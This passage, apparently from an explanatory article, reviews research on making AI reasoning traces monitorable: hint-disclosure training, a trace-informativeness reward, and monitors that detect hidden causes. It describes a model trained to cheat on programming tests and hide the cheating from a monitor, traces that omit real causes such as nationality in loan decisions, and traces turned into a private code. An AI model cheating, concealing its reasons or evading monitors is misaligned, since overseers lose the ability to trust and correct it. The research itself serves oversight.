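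The strongest test used DAPO-Math, a set of mathematics problems. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without hints, then tested it on 1,000 new problems with wrong hints added. They compared ordinary training only with CoT Gradient, because the masks needed too much computation at this scale. The two models were equally accurate without hints and followed wrong hints about equally often. When an answer followed a hint, the trace revealed the hint's influence less and less as ordinary training went on. With CoT Gradient, the share of these traces that revealed it implicitly rose to about 90%, and the share that acknowledged it explicitly held steady.

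The distinction between implicit and explicit disclosure matters for monitoring. If the trace discloses the hint only by including the hinted number, as in the arithmetic task, a monitor may not be able to tell where the number came from.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward the trace directly for being informative about the output. For a prompt $x$, the model writes $n$ traces $z_k$, each followed by an output $o_k$. The reward compares an output's probability after its own trace with its average probability after all the traces:

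$$r_k = \frac{1}{|o_k|}\,\ln\frac{p(o_k \mid x, z_k)}{\bar{p}_k}$$

Here $|o_k|$ is the output's length in tokens and $\bar{p}_k$ is its average probability after all $n$ traces. With two traces, a one-token output with probability 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after the other earns ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. If the probability is 0.8 after both, it earns nothing. This works like a swap test between traces for the same prompt. Anwar's team also limits how far training can change the outputs that follow a given trace, so that the model can't easily turn its traces into a private code.

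The experiment started with a model trained to cheat on programming tests and hide it from a monitor. The model cheated on 86.3% of tasks, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. After the new training, the model cheated on 26.6% of tasks and the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating, with false alarms on 3.9% of the programs that didn't cheat. Out of 1,000 programs, missed cheats fell from about 851 to 167. Most of that drop came from the model cheating less. If the monitor had still caught only 1.4% of the cheating, it would have missed about 262 cases.

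This reward does little to encourage a model to mention a hint that determines its answer every time, because all the traces would lead to the same answer and each would receive a reward near zero.

### What a monitor needs to know

AISI describes a typical monitor as another AI model that reviews an agent's actions and reasoning. The most direct evidence that such a monitor will find a cause is how often it detects known causes and how often it raises false alarms. How often models disclose prompt hints is also relevant, but this covers only causes that an experimenter planted, and the rate can vary greatly between kinds of hint.

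Swapping or editing a reasoning trace measures how much the trace influences the model's answer. If the answer hardly changes, a monitor has reason to doubt that the trace explains it. A large change shows that the trace matters, but the trace may still omit the real reason for the answer.

The direct effect is useful mainly as a warning. A large one means something may be influencing the answer without appearing in the text, but a small one doesn't guarantee that the text discloses the real reason. In the loan experiment, nationality could affect the answer almost entirely through the trace, if the trace described the same deficit as minor for a Canadian and serious for an American without mentioning nationality.

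A monitor could discover that pattern by comparing traces. If it submitted the same application twice and changed only the nationality, the two assessments of the deficit would differ. The monitor would first have to suspect nationality, or test every attribute in turn.
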